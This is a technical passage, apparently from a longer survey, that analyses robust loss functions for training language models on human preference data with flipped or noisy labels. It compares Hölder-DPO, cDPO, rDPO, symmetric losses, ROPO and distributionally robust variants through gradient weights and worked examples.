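The link is the same for every γ. Changing h to −h swaps q and 1 − q, which multiplies the weight by q/(1 − q) = e^h. The average pull on a pair is therefore zero exactly when the share of raters preferring the first response is σ(h).

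*Relationship between Hölder Divergence and Functional Density Power Divergence* (Kobayashi, 2025) describes γ as a trade-off between robustness to outliers and efficiency, meaning how much a method learns from a given amount of clean data. With only two outcomes, however, raising γ from 1 to 2 only rescales the loss, because the γ = 2 weight, 3q(1 − q)², is three quarters of the γ = 1 weight, 4q(1 − q)².

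In the earlier example, where a single multiplier θ scales true gaps of 1 and 8, flipping 5% of the labels lowered θ from 1 to 0.69 under the logistic loss and to 0.48 under the exponential. Under the Brier score, θ falls only to 0.88, and the model predicts that 71% of raters prefer A on the pairs with a gap of 1, when the true figure is 73%. Because the Brier score redescends, flips on the very clear pairs have almost no effect on θ. The remaining error comes from flips on the close pairs, and no redescending loss can remove it, because a flipped label on a close pair looks just like an ordinary dissenting one.

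### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, brought this idea to DPO. Minimising the DPO loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the data and the model, and that divergence is known to be sensitive to bad data. They replace it with the Hölder divergence, a wider family that Kanamori and Fujisawa had defined. Its score is

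S = φ(A/B) · B, where A is the average of q^γ over the data and B is the sum of q^(1+γ) over all possible outcomes

Here φ can be any function with φ(1) = −1 that never falls below −z^(1+γ). These conditions guarantee that no forecast scores better than the truth. Choosing φ(z) = γ − (1 + γ)z gives the density power score multiplied by γ, while the lower bound itself, φ(z) = −z^(1+γ), gives the related pseudo-spherical score. Fujisawa and colleagues use the first choice because only it also lets them estimate how many labels are wrong.

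The paper's robustness result, the redescending theorem, uses the influence function, a standard tool of robust statistics. If θ(ε) denotes the parameters that training reaches when a share ε of the labels is flipped, the influence function is the derivative of θ(ε) at ε = 0. It measures how strongly a small share of flipped labels moves the parameters. For DPO, a flipped pair enters this derivative with a weight of 1 − q, which rises to 1 as the correct preference becomes clearer. For Hölder-DPO, the weight is q^γ(1 − q), which falls to zero. If the gradients of the model's log-probabilities are bounded, the influence of a flipped pair under Hölder-DPO therefore vanishes as the true reward of the wrongly rejected response grows.

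The theorem applies only to a tiny amount of contamination. To cover datasets where a fifth or more of the labels are wrong, Fujisawa and colleagues also assume that flipped labels are so improbable under the correct model that their average q^γ is about zero. This assumption suits a rater who clicks the wrong button on a clear pair, but not flips on close pairs. A flipped label has a probability of 27% if the true gap is 1, and 50% on an exact tie.

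The loss that they train with also differs from the density power score in a way that matters for what it assumes about raters. The term B runs over every possible labelled pair, which nobody can compute for language, so they replace it with an average over the training pairs as labelled. The loss for one pair is then

ℓ(h) = γ q^(1+γ) − (1 + γ) q^γ, with gradient weight γ(1 + γ) q^γ (1 − q)²

The loss omits the term for the opposite label, (1 − q)^(1+γ). It still redescends, but the margin that minimises it changes. For γ below 2, the link is σ((2 − γ)h) instead of σ(h). The two links agree at γ = 1, where the loss is exactly the Brier score.

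At γ = 2, the default in Fujisawa and colleagues' experiments, minimising the loss recovers which response the majority prefers but not the size of the majority. The weight is 6q²(1 − q)², which is the same at h and −h, so the two penalties ℓ(h) and ℓ(−h) always add up to −1. If a share p of raters prefer A, the average loss is (2p − 1) · ℓ(h) plus a constant. When p is above one half, this keeps falling as the margin rises, so majorities of 51% and 99% both send the margin towards infinity. The hinge loss also recovers only the majority's choice, but its average is minimised at a margin of 1. Fujisawa and colleagues list the coarseness of their approximation among the method's limitations.

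### Which other losses redescend?

The Hölder-DPO paper states in its abstract that no existing alignment method redescends. The supporting theorem covers five losses, and the result can be confirmed for four of them from their gradient weights. DPO's weight tends to 1, and IPO's grows without limit. The weights of cDPO and rDPO, two variants that assume a known flip rate c, level off at 1 − c and (1 − c)/(1 − 2c) respectively.

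The paper's entry for IPO mistakenly puts a logistic function inside the square, which changes the loss from a squared error in the margin to a squared error in a probability. The loss as printed would redescend. The proof uses the gradient of the squared margin error, which is the correct IPO loss, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

The fifth loss is Dr. DPO, a distributionally robust variant of DPO, and here the conclusion depends on an average. Dr. DPO minimises −β′ log(average of q^(1/β′)), where β′ is a positive constant. Differentiating gives each pair a weight of

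(1 − q) · q^(1/β′) / (average of q^(1/β′))

The proof averages the denominator over flipped pairs only. When all of those pairs become strongly contradicted together, the numerator and denominator shrink at the same rate, and the weight stays near 1. But the training gradient in the same appendix averages over the whole dataset, so correctly labelled pairs keep the denominator well above zero while the numerator approaches zero. In a batch of 64 pairs with β′ = 1, where 63 have a margin of 1 and one has a margin of −4, the contradicted pair gets a weight of 0.025, compared with 0.98 under DPO. On this calculation, Dr. DPO does redescend, with 1/β′ in the role of γ.

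Losses outside the theorem can also redescend. For example, the f-PO family has the simplified loss f(σ(h)), where f is a chosen convex function. With the Jensen-Shannon choice of f, the loss is bounded, so the weight again falls to zero. Redescending is therefore less unusual among preference losses than the paper suggests, though Hölder-DPO appears to be the first loss designed to have this property.

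### Estimating how many labels are wrong

Hölder-DPO also gives an estimate of the flip rate. If flipped labels contribute almost nothing to the loss, then training fits the model to the clean data scaled down by 1 − ε. Fujisawa and colleagues add a scale factor ξ to the model to absorb this shrinkage, and the best ξ has a closed form, the ratio A/B. On a real dataset, averaging over the training pairs makes this ratio at least 1, because q^(1+γ) is never larger than q^γ, so it cannot be a share of clean labels. They correct it by multiplying by the average q:

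ξ = (average of q) · (sum of q^γ) / (sum of q^(1+γ)), and the estimated flip rate is 1 − ξ

The estimate is exact if the model gives every clean label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0. The procedure then ranks the pairs by q and marks the lowest ones as mislabelled, up to the estimated share. It needs no verified labels and no gradient for each pair, so it takes little labour or compute on large datasets.

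It wrongly counts honest disagreement as error. If there are a hundred pairs that the model cannot distinguish from one another, each with a true gap of 1, raters who follow Bradley-Terry and make no slips will label about 73 of them one way and 27 the other. At γ = 2 the loss pushes the shared margin upwards without limit, so q approaches 1 for the 73 labels and 0 for the 27, and the estimated flip rate approaches 27%. Even with the correct margins, the formula would give 14%.

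Fujisawa and colleagues estimated a flip rate of about 25% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, without adding any flips of their own. They point out that this fits earlier reports of inconsistent labels in the dataset. But a dataset of close pairs with no labeling mistakes could produce the same estimate.

### The same divergence applied to odds

Basu's divergence also appears in a method that treats contradicted pairs in the opposite way. In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) present DPO as matching odds. Let R = e^(−h), the model's odds against the observed label. If 80% of raters prefer A, the odds against A are 0.25, and training should bring R to that value. Their framework, Bregman preference optimization, measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, which depends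 on a chosen convex function, the generator. They prove that with enough model capacity, every generator leads to the same optimal model. One generator gives DPO, and another, with a parameter λ, comes from Basu's divergence.

The raw Basu version has gradients that grow with λ, so Kim and colleagues rescale it to match DPO at the start of training. For this scaled Basu loss, they give the size of the gradient with respect to R as (R^λ + R^(−λ−1))/4. Since R changes at the rate −R as h rises, multiplying by R converts this into a weight on the margin:

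gradient weight = (e^(−(λ+1)h) + e^(λh)) / 4

Replacing h with −h multiplies this weight by e^h, as in the density power family, so the link is σ(h) for every λ. At λ = −0.5 the loss is e^(−h/2), the rescaled exponential loss that also has the logistic link.

| Loss | h = −4 | h = −1 | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 4 | Weight at −4 ÷ weight at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 2 |
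| Density power, γ = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.42 |
| Brier (density power, γ = 1) | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| Hölder-DPO training loss, γ = 2 | 0.002 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Scaled Basu, λ = −0.5 | 3.7 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 7 |
| Scaled Basu, λ = 0.5 | 101 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.85 | 202 |

At h = −4, the scaled Basu loss with λ = 0.5 gives a pair about a hundred times the logistic weight, while the Brier score gives it about a fourteenth of that weight. Both losses come from the same divergence, but they raise different quantities to a power. The density power score uses the probability of the observed label, which is tiny when the label is surprising, whereas Bregman preference optimization uses the odds against that label, which are then huge. A developer who uses the density power score therefore assumes that a strongly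 contradicted label is a mistake, while one who uses Bregman preference optimization assumes that it is the most informative label in the batch.

In the example with the multiplier θ, flipping 5% of the labels shrinks θ to 0.38 under the scaled Basu loss with λ = 0.5. The model then predicts a 59% preference on pairs with a gap of 1, where the true share is 73%. This is a worse result than the exponential loss gives.

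Kim and colleagues describe λ as a control on how much training favours confident pairs, not as a statement about rater error. In their example of a confident pair, R is far below 1, so the model already agrees with the label. When λ is above zero, the weight on such pairs rises again at large positive margins and the loss has no lower limit (last row of the table), so training raises the margin of a pair with a single label faster and faster. Kim and colleagues found that small values of R could produce very large gradients, and in their dialogue experiments they clipped R at a minimum of 0.01, which corresponds to a margin of 4.6.

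The experiments often used milder settings than λ = 0.5. The summarization runs and the runs on the larger Mistral and Llama models used λ = −0.5, which gives a weight of 3.7 at h = −4. In dialogue, however, λ = 1.2 had the highest win rate, and it gives a weight of about 1,660 at the same margin. Some of the larger runs also clipped R from above, at 30 or 100. The gradient on a contradicted pair then grows exponentially as its margin falls, but only down to about −3.4 or −4.6. Below that the clipped loss is flat and the pair gets no gradient.

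Heavy weight on contradicted pairs makes more sense when a developer has a separate reason to trust the labels. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to data where each response also carries a safe or unsafe flag. It swaps the label if raters preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, and drops the pair if both responses are unsafe. It then multiplies R by e^C, for a positive constant C, wherever a safe response beats an unsafe one. The loss therefore treats such a pair as contradicted from the first step, before training has moved the model toward either response. With C = 2 and λ = 0.5, the starting weight is 5.1, against 0.88 for the logistic loss. Nguyen and colleagues fault the logistic loss because its weight levels off. The same amplification applies if the safety flag is wrong.

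### What a redescending loss gives up

A redescending loss gives almost no gradient to a label that strongly contradicts the model, whether the label is wrong or correct. A correct label therefore does little to fix a pair that the model ranks confidently in the wrong order. Suppose a model trains on one such pair alone, in small steps of plain gradient descent, with each loss scaled to have the same weight at h = 0. Raising the margin from −4 to 0 takes about 3.5 times as many steps under the Brier score as under the logistic loss, and about 43 times as many under Hölder-DPO's training loss at γ = 2. From −8, the Brier score takes about 84 times as many steps as the logistic loss.

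If the model strongly contradicts a label, that is some evidence against the label, but it is only as reliable as the other pairs the model was trained on. If most raters share a bias towards longer answers, a redescending loss reduces the weight of labels from raters who don't share it towards zero, while the logistic loss keeps giving those labels nearly full weight.

Some of the pairs that Hölder-DPO removed from HH-RLHF show how hard it is to tell whether a label is wrong. In one, a user asks where to hide a camera or tracker among another person's belongings. Both replies offer suggestions, and the rater rejected the more informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues treat this as a flipped label, because a rater judging helpfulness should have preferred the more informative reply. But a rater judging harm would have had good reason to prefer the less informative one.

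The paper acknowledges that its method takes the majority opinion in the data as the target and filters out minority opinions as noise. It considers this reasonable for removing toxic language or following instructions, where most people share a standard, but potentially harmful in discussions where people are forming opinions. For those discussions, it recommends methods that protect under-represented groups.

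## Losses built for a constant flip rate

A redescending loss discounts suspect labels through its shape and contains no estimate of how often raters err. A developer can instead put that error rate into the loss. Christiano and colleagues did this by assuming that raters sometimes answer at random, which is equivalent to a flip rate ε of 5%. Later losses based on the same assumption treat suspect labels in very different ways.

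### The exact likelihood

Suppose that a rater forms an honest preference according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that the recorded label then reverses it with probability ε, whatever the pair. Let q = σ(h) be the model's probability that the honest preference matches the label. The label can arise in two ways: from a matching preference that nothing flipped, or from an opposite preference that a slip reversed. Together these have probability (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q), so the likelihood loss is

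ℓ(h) = −log[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(h)]

This loss never exceeds −log ε, which is 2.3 at a flip rate of 10%, the rate used in the examples below. Its gradient weight has a simple reading:

gradient weight = r − q, where r = (1 − ε)q / [ε + (1 − 2ε)q]

By Bayes' rule, r is the probability that the label matches the rater's honest preference, given the model's scores and the recorded label. At h = −4, the probability that the rater honestly prefers the labelled response is 1.8% before the label is recorded and 14% after, and the weight is the difference, 0.12. The weight peaks at 0.50 near h = −1.1. At h = −2.2, a slip and an honest dissent are equally likely, and below that a slip is more likely. The weight keeps falling towards zero as h decreases, so the loss of Christiano and colleagues was already redescending, as a by-product of ordinary maximum likelihood.

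If the assumed flip rate is right, minimising this loss recovers the true margins. In the earlier example with a single multiplier θ, 5% flips lowered θ from 1 to 0.69 under the logistic loss. Using the exact likelihood with ε = 0.05 brings θ back to 1.

### Label smoothing

Eric Mitchell proposed a simpler use of the flip rate in a 2023 note on what he called conservative DPO, or cDPO. It charges the model for both possible labels, in proportion to the chance of each:

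ℓ(h) = −(1 − ε) log σ(h) − ε log σ(−h)

cDPO's loss uses label smoothing, a standard technique from image classification that replaces the training target of 1 with a soft label such as 0.9. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the loss from the exact likelihood with Jensen's inequality. The logarithm is concave, so the log of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logs. Applying this to (1 − ε)σ(h) + εσ(−h) shows that cDPO's loss is an upper bound on the likelihood loss.

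The bound is exact at h = 0, where both losses equal 0.69, but loose for pairs where the model disagrees with the label. From h = −4 to h = −8, the likelihood loss rises only from 2.2 to 2.3, while cDPO's rises from 3.6 to 7.2. The approximation therefore fails on the pairs where allowing for annotator error matters most.

cDPO's gradient weight is (1 − ε) − q, which is 0.88 at h = −4, against 0.98 for DPO. The likelihood compares q with r, which depends on how strongly the model contradicts the label. cDPO compares it with a fixed 90%, as if nothing could be learned about a label from the pair it belongs to.

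Smoothing makes a larger difference on pairs that the model gets right. The weight reaches zero at q = 1 − ε, where the margin is log((1 − ε)/ε), or about 2.2 for ε = 0.1. Above that point the loss pushes the margin back down, with a weight no larger than ε in size. This gives DPO a finite target, much as IPO does, and prevents the unbounded growth in margins that single labels cause.

However, smoothing corrects for flipped labels in the wrong direction. Suppose the true gap is 1, so that 73% of raters honestly prefer A. If 10% of the labels are flipped, 68% favour A, and plain DPO converges to 68%. cDPO applies the flip rate again and converges to 65%. With the multiplier θ and 5% flips, cDPO lowers θ to 0.49, compared with 0.69 under the logistic loss. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *ROPO* that cDPO tolerates noise only at ε = 0.5. At that setting the loss is the same for h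 and −h, so the model learns nothing from the labels.

### An unbiased correction

Chowdhury and colleagues took a third route, adapting a method that Nagarajan Natarajan and others had published in 2013 for classification with noisy labels. They looked for a loss whose average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the unflipped label. Write L(h) for the logistic loss and ℓ(h) for the one to be found. Averaging over flips must give the right answer whichever response the rater honestly preferred:

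(1 − ε)ℓ(h) + εℓ(−h) = L(h)

(1 − ε)ℓ(−h) + εℓ(h) = L(−h)

Solving these two equations gives robust DPO, or rDPO:

ℓ(h) = [(1 − ε)L(h) − εL(−h)] / (1 − 2ε)

At a flip rate of ε = 0.1, the rDPO loss is 1.125 times the penalty for the observed label minus 0.125 times the penalty for the opposite label. Its gradient weight is 1.125 − q, where q is the model's probability for the observed label, so rDPO in effect trains q toward 112.5%. At h = −4 the weight is 1.11, which is higher than DPO's.

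| Loss at ε = 0.1 | Target | h = −4 | h = −1 | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 4 | Weight at −4 ÷ weight at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| Exact likelihood | r, varies with h | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| cDPO | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.08, downwards | 2.2 |
| rDPO | 1.125 | 1.11 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 1.8 |

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, also describe cDPO as the Jensen bound and rDPO as an unbiased correction of the same likelihood. Yet losses derived from this one noise model treat a suspect label in three different ways: they nearly ignore it, give it slightly less weight than DPO does, or give it more. The flip rate alone therefore doesn't determine how a loss handles contradicted pairs.

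Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO moves the model further in the wrong direction on a flipped pair than DPO or cDPO does. They argue that it also moves the model further in the right direction on the correct pairs, which outnumber the flipped ones. rDPO relies on the correct labels to cancel the flipped ones on average, without trying to identify which labels are flipped. It therefore recovers θ = 1 in the multiplier example, as the exact likelihood does.

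Cancellation requires many labels that bear on the same margin. The logistic loss satisfies L(−h) = L(h) + h, which puts both variants in a simpler form:

cDPO: L(h) + εh

rDPO: L(h) − εh/(1 − 2ε)

cDPO taxes the margin and rDPO subsidises it. On a single pair rDPO's loss has no lower bound, because L(h) approaches zero while the second term keeps falling. Its weight never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125. Under DPO each further unit of margin takes more updates than the last, but under rDPO the number levels off. A network that can learn each label separately will therefore reach extreme margins sooner with rDPO than with DPO, and will do so on flipped pairs as well.

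The loss also becomes noisier as margins grow. For a pair with a true margin of 4 and 10% flips, rDPO's loss averages 0.018 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Chowdhury and colleagues limit this noise in their theory by assuming that the model's parameters, and hence its margins, are bounded. For models whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, they prove that flips at rate ε multiply the estimation error by about 1/(1 − 2ε). Matching the accuracy of clean data then takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, or 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%.

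They argue that the exact likelihood is also biased, because its average over flips differs from the clean DPO loss. This bias affects the loss's value but not the margin h that minimises it. If a share s of the labels favours A and the flip rate is ε, the exact likelihood and rDPO are both minimised where σ(h) = (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which corrects exactly for the flips.

The same formula shows how a wrong guess at ε affects both losses. Suppose the labels contain no flips and 95% of raters prefer A, but the developer assumes a flip rate of 10%. The formula gives 106%, which no finite margin can match, so both losses push the margin up without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate as known in their theory and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice.

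### Losses that need no flip rate

Some losses have minimisers that a constant flip rate cannot move, so the developer doesn't need to know the rate. The idea goes back to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, who introduced the constant-flip model to learning theory in 1988. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls one of their results central to the subject. If a classifier is wrong on a share R of cases, it disagrees with a share

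ε + (1 − 2ε)R

of the noisy labels. This rises steadily with R, so the classifier that agrees best with the noisy labels is also the best one on the clean labels. At a flip rate of 20%, models that misorder 10% and 15% of pairs disagree with 26% and 29% of the labels. The order survives, but the gap shrinks from five points to three, so telling the two models apart takes more data. The standard bound on the number of examples grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as for rDPO.

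Counting errors gives no gradient to train on, but the argument extends to any symmetric loss, meaning one for which ℓ(h) + ℓ(−h) equals a constant K. The average loss on a pair under random flips is

(1 − ε)ℓ(h) + εℓ(−h) = (1 − ε)ℓ(h) + ε(K − ℓ(h))

= (1 − 2ε)ℓ(h) + εK

The noisy loss is the clean loss times a positive number, plus a constant, so both have the same minimiser. This holds for any kind of model and any flip rate below one half. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) credits the sufficient condition, symmetry, to Manwani and Sastry. The paper proves that symmetry is also necessary for flips to leave the ordering of all possible models unchanged, including models that give random scores.

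Nishimori and colleagues brought symmetric losses to preference training under the name SymPO, or symmetric preference optimization. They consider three:

| Loss | Formula | Weight at h = −4 | Weight at h = 0 | Weight at h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | σ(−h) | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Ramp | ½ − h/2, clipped to lie between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unhinged | 1 − h | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sigmoid and ramp losses are redescending, meaning they discount labels the model contradicts, while the unhinged loss always gives every pair the same weight. The Brier score is redescending but not symmetric, so flips on close pairs still shifted θ to 0.88 under it. Discounting contradicted labels and being immune to a constant flip rate are therefore separate properties. Hölder-DPO's training loss at γ = 2 has both. Its penalties at h and −h always sum to −1, so the two-line proof above gives it a guarantee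 that doesn't depend on flipped labels falling on clear pairs.

Because of this immunity, the developer can't recover preference probabilities from the trained model. As with Hölder-DPO's training loss at γ = 2, the average loss when a share p of raters prefer A is (2p − 1)ℓ(h) plus a constant, so every majority gets the same margin, whatever its size. Under the sigmoid loss that margin is infinite. Any loss whose minimiser ignores flips has this limitation, because a 10% flip rate turns a 95% majority into 86%, and the loss must then give the same margin to both.

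The best margin still has the correct sign, so the minimiser ranks responses in the true order, which is enough to improve on the reference model. The proof by Nishimori and colleagues assumes that for every pair, most raters prefer the truly better response, that the data cover every possible pair, and that training reaches the minimum.

Real training stops well before that, so the size of the majority does affect the margins. Under the sigmoid loss, the average gradient on a pair's margin is proportional to 2p − 1, so the margins in a group of similar pairs with a 99% majority initially move 49 times as fast as those in a group with a 51% majority. The final gap between the two groups' margins depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* analyses noisy preference training after a finite number of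 steps for this reason, covering DPO, IPO, SLiC and other losses.

### Why convex losses can fail under random flips

Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved in 2010 that minimising any of a large class of convex losses, called convex potentials, can fail when labels are flipped at random. A convex potential is a differentiable convex loss that never rises, slopes downwards at zero and approaches zero at large margins. The logistic and exponential losses are examples. For any nonzero flip rate, Long and Servedio construct data that a linear model could classify perfectly before the flips, but after the flips, minimising a convex potential over linear models does no better than guessing.

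A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that the score of a response is a weighted sum of its accuracy and its length, that the more accurate response is always better, and that raters always recognise it. Flips then reverse 10% of the labels at random. The pairs come in three kinds, with gaps measured as the better response minus the worse one:

| Share of pairs | Accuracy gap | Length gap | Margin under the logistic loss |
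|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 2.45 |
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.14 |

A model that scores accuracy alone ranks every pair correctly, but minimizing the logistic loss with unlimited data gives accuracy a weight of 2.45 and length a weight of 9.27, which misorders half the pairs. With 10% flips, the loss on any pair is lowest at a margin of 2.2, so the pairs with a large accuracy gap hold the accuracy weight near that value. Accuracy then contributes a margin of only 0.05 to the other pairs. Rewarding length moves the second kind of pair much closer to 2.2, which reduces the loss on those pairs by more than it increases the loss on the third kind. Without flips, nothing would hold the accuracy weight down, and minimizing the logistic loss would produce the right ranking.

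cDPO misorders the same half of the pairs. The exact likelihood, rDPO and the sigmoid loss all have their lowest values where the ranking is correct.

The unhinged loss also gets this example right. It is convex, but it isn't a convex potential because it has no lower bound. A pair with a large accuracy gap has a loss of 1 − h when its label is right and 1 + h when it is flipped, so at a 10% flip rate its average loss is 1 − 0.8h. A larger margin h always lowers this average, so nothing keeps the accuracy weight small. Van Rooyen and colleagues attribute this to large gains on correctly ordered pairs, which compensate for the large penalties on flipped ones.

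The unhinged loss is the only convex loss that is symmetric. If ℓ is convex and ℓ(−h) = K − ℓ(h), then ℓ is also concave, and only a straight line is both. A straight line has no minimum, so the scores must be limited to a range, such as −B to B. The best score is then B when the majority is in favour and −B when it is against, whatever the size of the majority.

Strong regularisation makes other losses behave in much the same way. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that a heavy enough penalty on the size of a linear model's parameters leads any twice-differentiable convex potential to the unhinged solution. The penalty keeps margins close to zero, where every smooth loss is approximately linear, so only the slope of the loss at zero matters. A DPO run that keeps its margins small should therefore gain some of this robustness, even if the developer did not intend it.

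The squared loss is a different kind of exception. Applying Natarajan's correction to IPO's (h − c)² gives (h − c/(1 − 2ε))² plus a constant, so the correction only raises the target, by 25% at a flip rate of 10%. Without the correction, flips shrink every margin of a linear model by the same factor, which doesn't change the ranking. With a linear model, IPO therefore tolerates constant flips even though it puts no upper limit on the weight of a bad label.

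A loss that tolerates flips gives the same ranking as it would with clean labels, but that ranking can still be wrong. In the accuracy and length example, the squared loss misorders half the pairs with or without flips, because it also penalises margins above its target.

All these failures occur only when the model cannot fit every pair. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that if the model can set each margin freely, flips at a constant rate do not harm the ranking under any loss that gets the majority right on clean labels. Flips move a majority of p to ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which stays on the same side of one half. Language models are far more flexible than linear ones, so Long and Servedio's theorem is less of a concern for DPO. But this assumes enough labels to reveal each majority. With one label per pair, a flexible model can also memorise the flips, and no result in this classical theory protects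 against that.

### When raters favour one model's answers

Nishimori and colleagues claim a wider guarantee than the two-line proof provides. They allow the flip rate to depend on which response is better. Let π be the share of pairs in which the rater honestly prefers the first response, ε₁ the flip rate in those cases and ε₂ the flip rate in the others. Swapping the two responses at random changes nothing about the loss, since the margin and the label reverse together. After the swap, they argue, the noise is equivalent to a constant flip rate of

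πε₁ + (1 − π)ε₂

They intend this to cover raters who favour one source, such as GPT-4 over GPT-3.5. Liang and colleagues assert the same equivalence in passing.

The argument works for a bias towards whichever response appears first on the screen. If the order is random, each pair has the same chance of being affected, so the flip rate is constant. Random ordering doesn't even out favouritism towards a source, because a response keeps its source wherever it appears.

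Suppose that in every pair GPT-4 wrote the first response and GPT-3.5 wrote the second, and that 45% of raters prefer GPT-4's response. Those raters always report their preference. The other 55% prefer GPT-3.5's response, but 40% of their labels favour GPT-4. The formula gives a constant flip rate of 22%. At that rate, 47% of all labels would favour GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 would correctly be ahead. The actual share favouring GPT-4 is 45% + 0.4 × 55% = 67%.

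A symmetric loss, like any other loss that follows the majority of labels, then ranks the GPT-4 responses higher. With these flip rates, the ranking reverses whenever more than a sixth but fewer than half of the raters actually prefer GPT-4. The formula gives the correct average flip rate, but all the flips fall on labels that should have gone to GPT-3.5, and random swapping doesn't spread them out.

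The proof computes only the average flip rate after swapping, then treats it as the rate for every pair. The published version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), repeats the claim that asymmetric noise can be treated as symmetric. According to the preprint's limitations section, the theory assumes noise that doesn't depend on the pair, whereas raters mislabel similar responses more often, for example. Source favouritism falls under the same limitation, and handling it requires a flip rate that varies between pairs.

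### ROPO's blend of two losses

Liang and colleagues looked for a compromise between a loss that is immune to flips and one that recovers probabilities. ROPO, short for robust preference optimization, adds the sigmoid loss to the logistic one:

ℓ(h) = (4α/(1 + α)²) · [−log σ(h) + ασ(−h)]

gradient weight = (4α/(1 + α)²) · (1 − q)(1 + αq)

The constant α sets the share of the sigmoid loss, and the factor in front scales the largest weight to 1. At the default α = 14, the weight is 1.00 at h = 0 and 0.31 at h = −4. The exact likelihood with ε = 0.1 discounts a pair at h = −4 by about the same proportion. As h falls further, ROPO's weight levels off at 0.25, while the likelihood's goes to zero. ROPO therefore assumes that a label is never certainly wrong, however strongly the model contradicts it.

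Liang and colleagues kept the logistic part because its aggressive weighting can help when the data are clean and its softer probabilities may keep a model from discriminating against minorities. The logistic part also gives the blended loss a finite best margin. With α = 14, this margin is 2.0 for a 60% majority and 4.8 for a 90% majority, compared with 0.4 and 2.2 under plain DPO. Larger majorities still get larger margins, but σ(h) badly overstates the size of the majority, giving 88% when the true figure is 60%.

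ROPO also alternates between training and removing the pairs with the highest loss, and it generates new comparisons for the prompts it drops. Removing pairs this way requires flipped labels to have higher losses than clean ones even before training has finished. Liang and colleagues prove that with a 30% flip rate and pairs on which 60% of raters agree, DPO's loss guarantees this order only when the model's probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their final values. The sigmoid loss guarantees it when they are within 50 points.

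In the proof, however, a clean label is one that agrees with the majority, so honest disagreement counts as mislabelling, as it does in Hölder-DPO's estimate of the flip rate.

### Preparing for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) requires the developer to specify how far the true data might be from the recorded data, rather than a flip rate. It then trains the model to minimize its loss in the worst case within that range.

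The loss in Dr. DPO, which Junkang Wu and others introduced in 2024, is −β′ log(average of q^(1/β′)). This formula corresponds to a best case, although Luo and colleagues describe Dr. DPO as a hedge against worst-case noise that treats all comparisons alike. Minimising it is the same as reweighting the pairs to make the average DPO loss as low as possible, with a penalty for departing from equal weights. The reweighting gives more weight to pairs whose labels already match the model's preferences and less to pairs whose labels contradict them.

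An adversary would instead shift weight towards pairs with a high loss. The worst-case counterpart of the formula is β′ log(average of q^(−1/β′)). At β′ = 1 this is the log of the average of 1 + e^(−h), so it has the same minimiser as the exponential loss. The earlier examples showed that the exponential loss is much more vulnerable to flips than the logistic loss, so guarding against neglected pairs conflicts with guarding against wrong labels.

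Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of earlier worst-case methods in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. An adversary who can change the whole dataset may put weight on prompts and responses that hardly ever occur, so the model trains for situations that don't matter in practice. They argue that developers know where their prompts and responses come from, and that only the preferences are uncertain. Their method, DPO-PRO, therefore lets the adversary change only the share of raters who prefer A.

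DPO-PRO starts from a soft label s, such as the share of several raters who chose A or a probability from a reward model. The adversary may replace s with any p for which (p − s)² ≤ ρs(1 − s), where the developer sets ρ. The DPO loss is linear in p, so the worst choice is always at one end of the range:

p = s + √(ρs(1 − s)) if the model favours B

p = s − √(ρs(1 − s)) if the model favours A

with p kept between 0 and 1. Since the penalties for the two labels differ by exactly the size of the margin, this amounts to adding √(ρs(1 − s)) · |h| to the ordinary loss, apart from the cases where p reaches 0 or 1. The method costs almost nothing to compute.

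The added term is largest for evenly split pairs, and it can outweigh the preference. At ρ = 0.1, a 60% majority for A becomes 44.5% if the model favours A and 75.5% if it favours B. In either case, the loss pushes the margin back to zero. The same happens for every majority below about 65%, so DPO-PRO treats these pairs as ties, whereas a symmetric loss would push the margin as far as it could even for a 51% majority.

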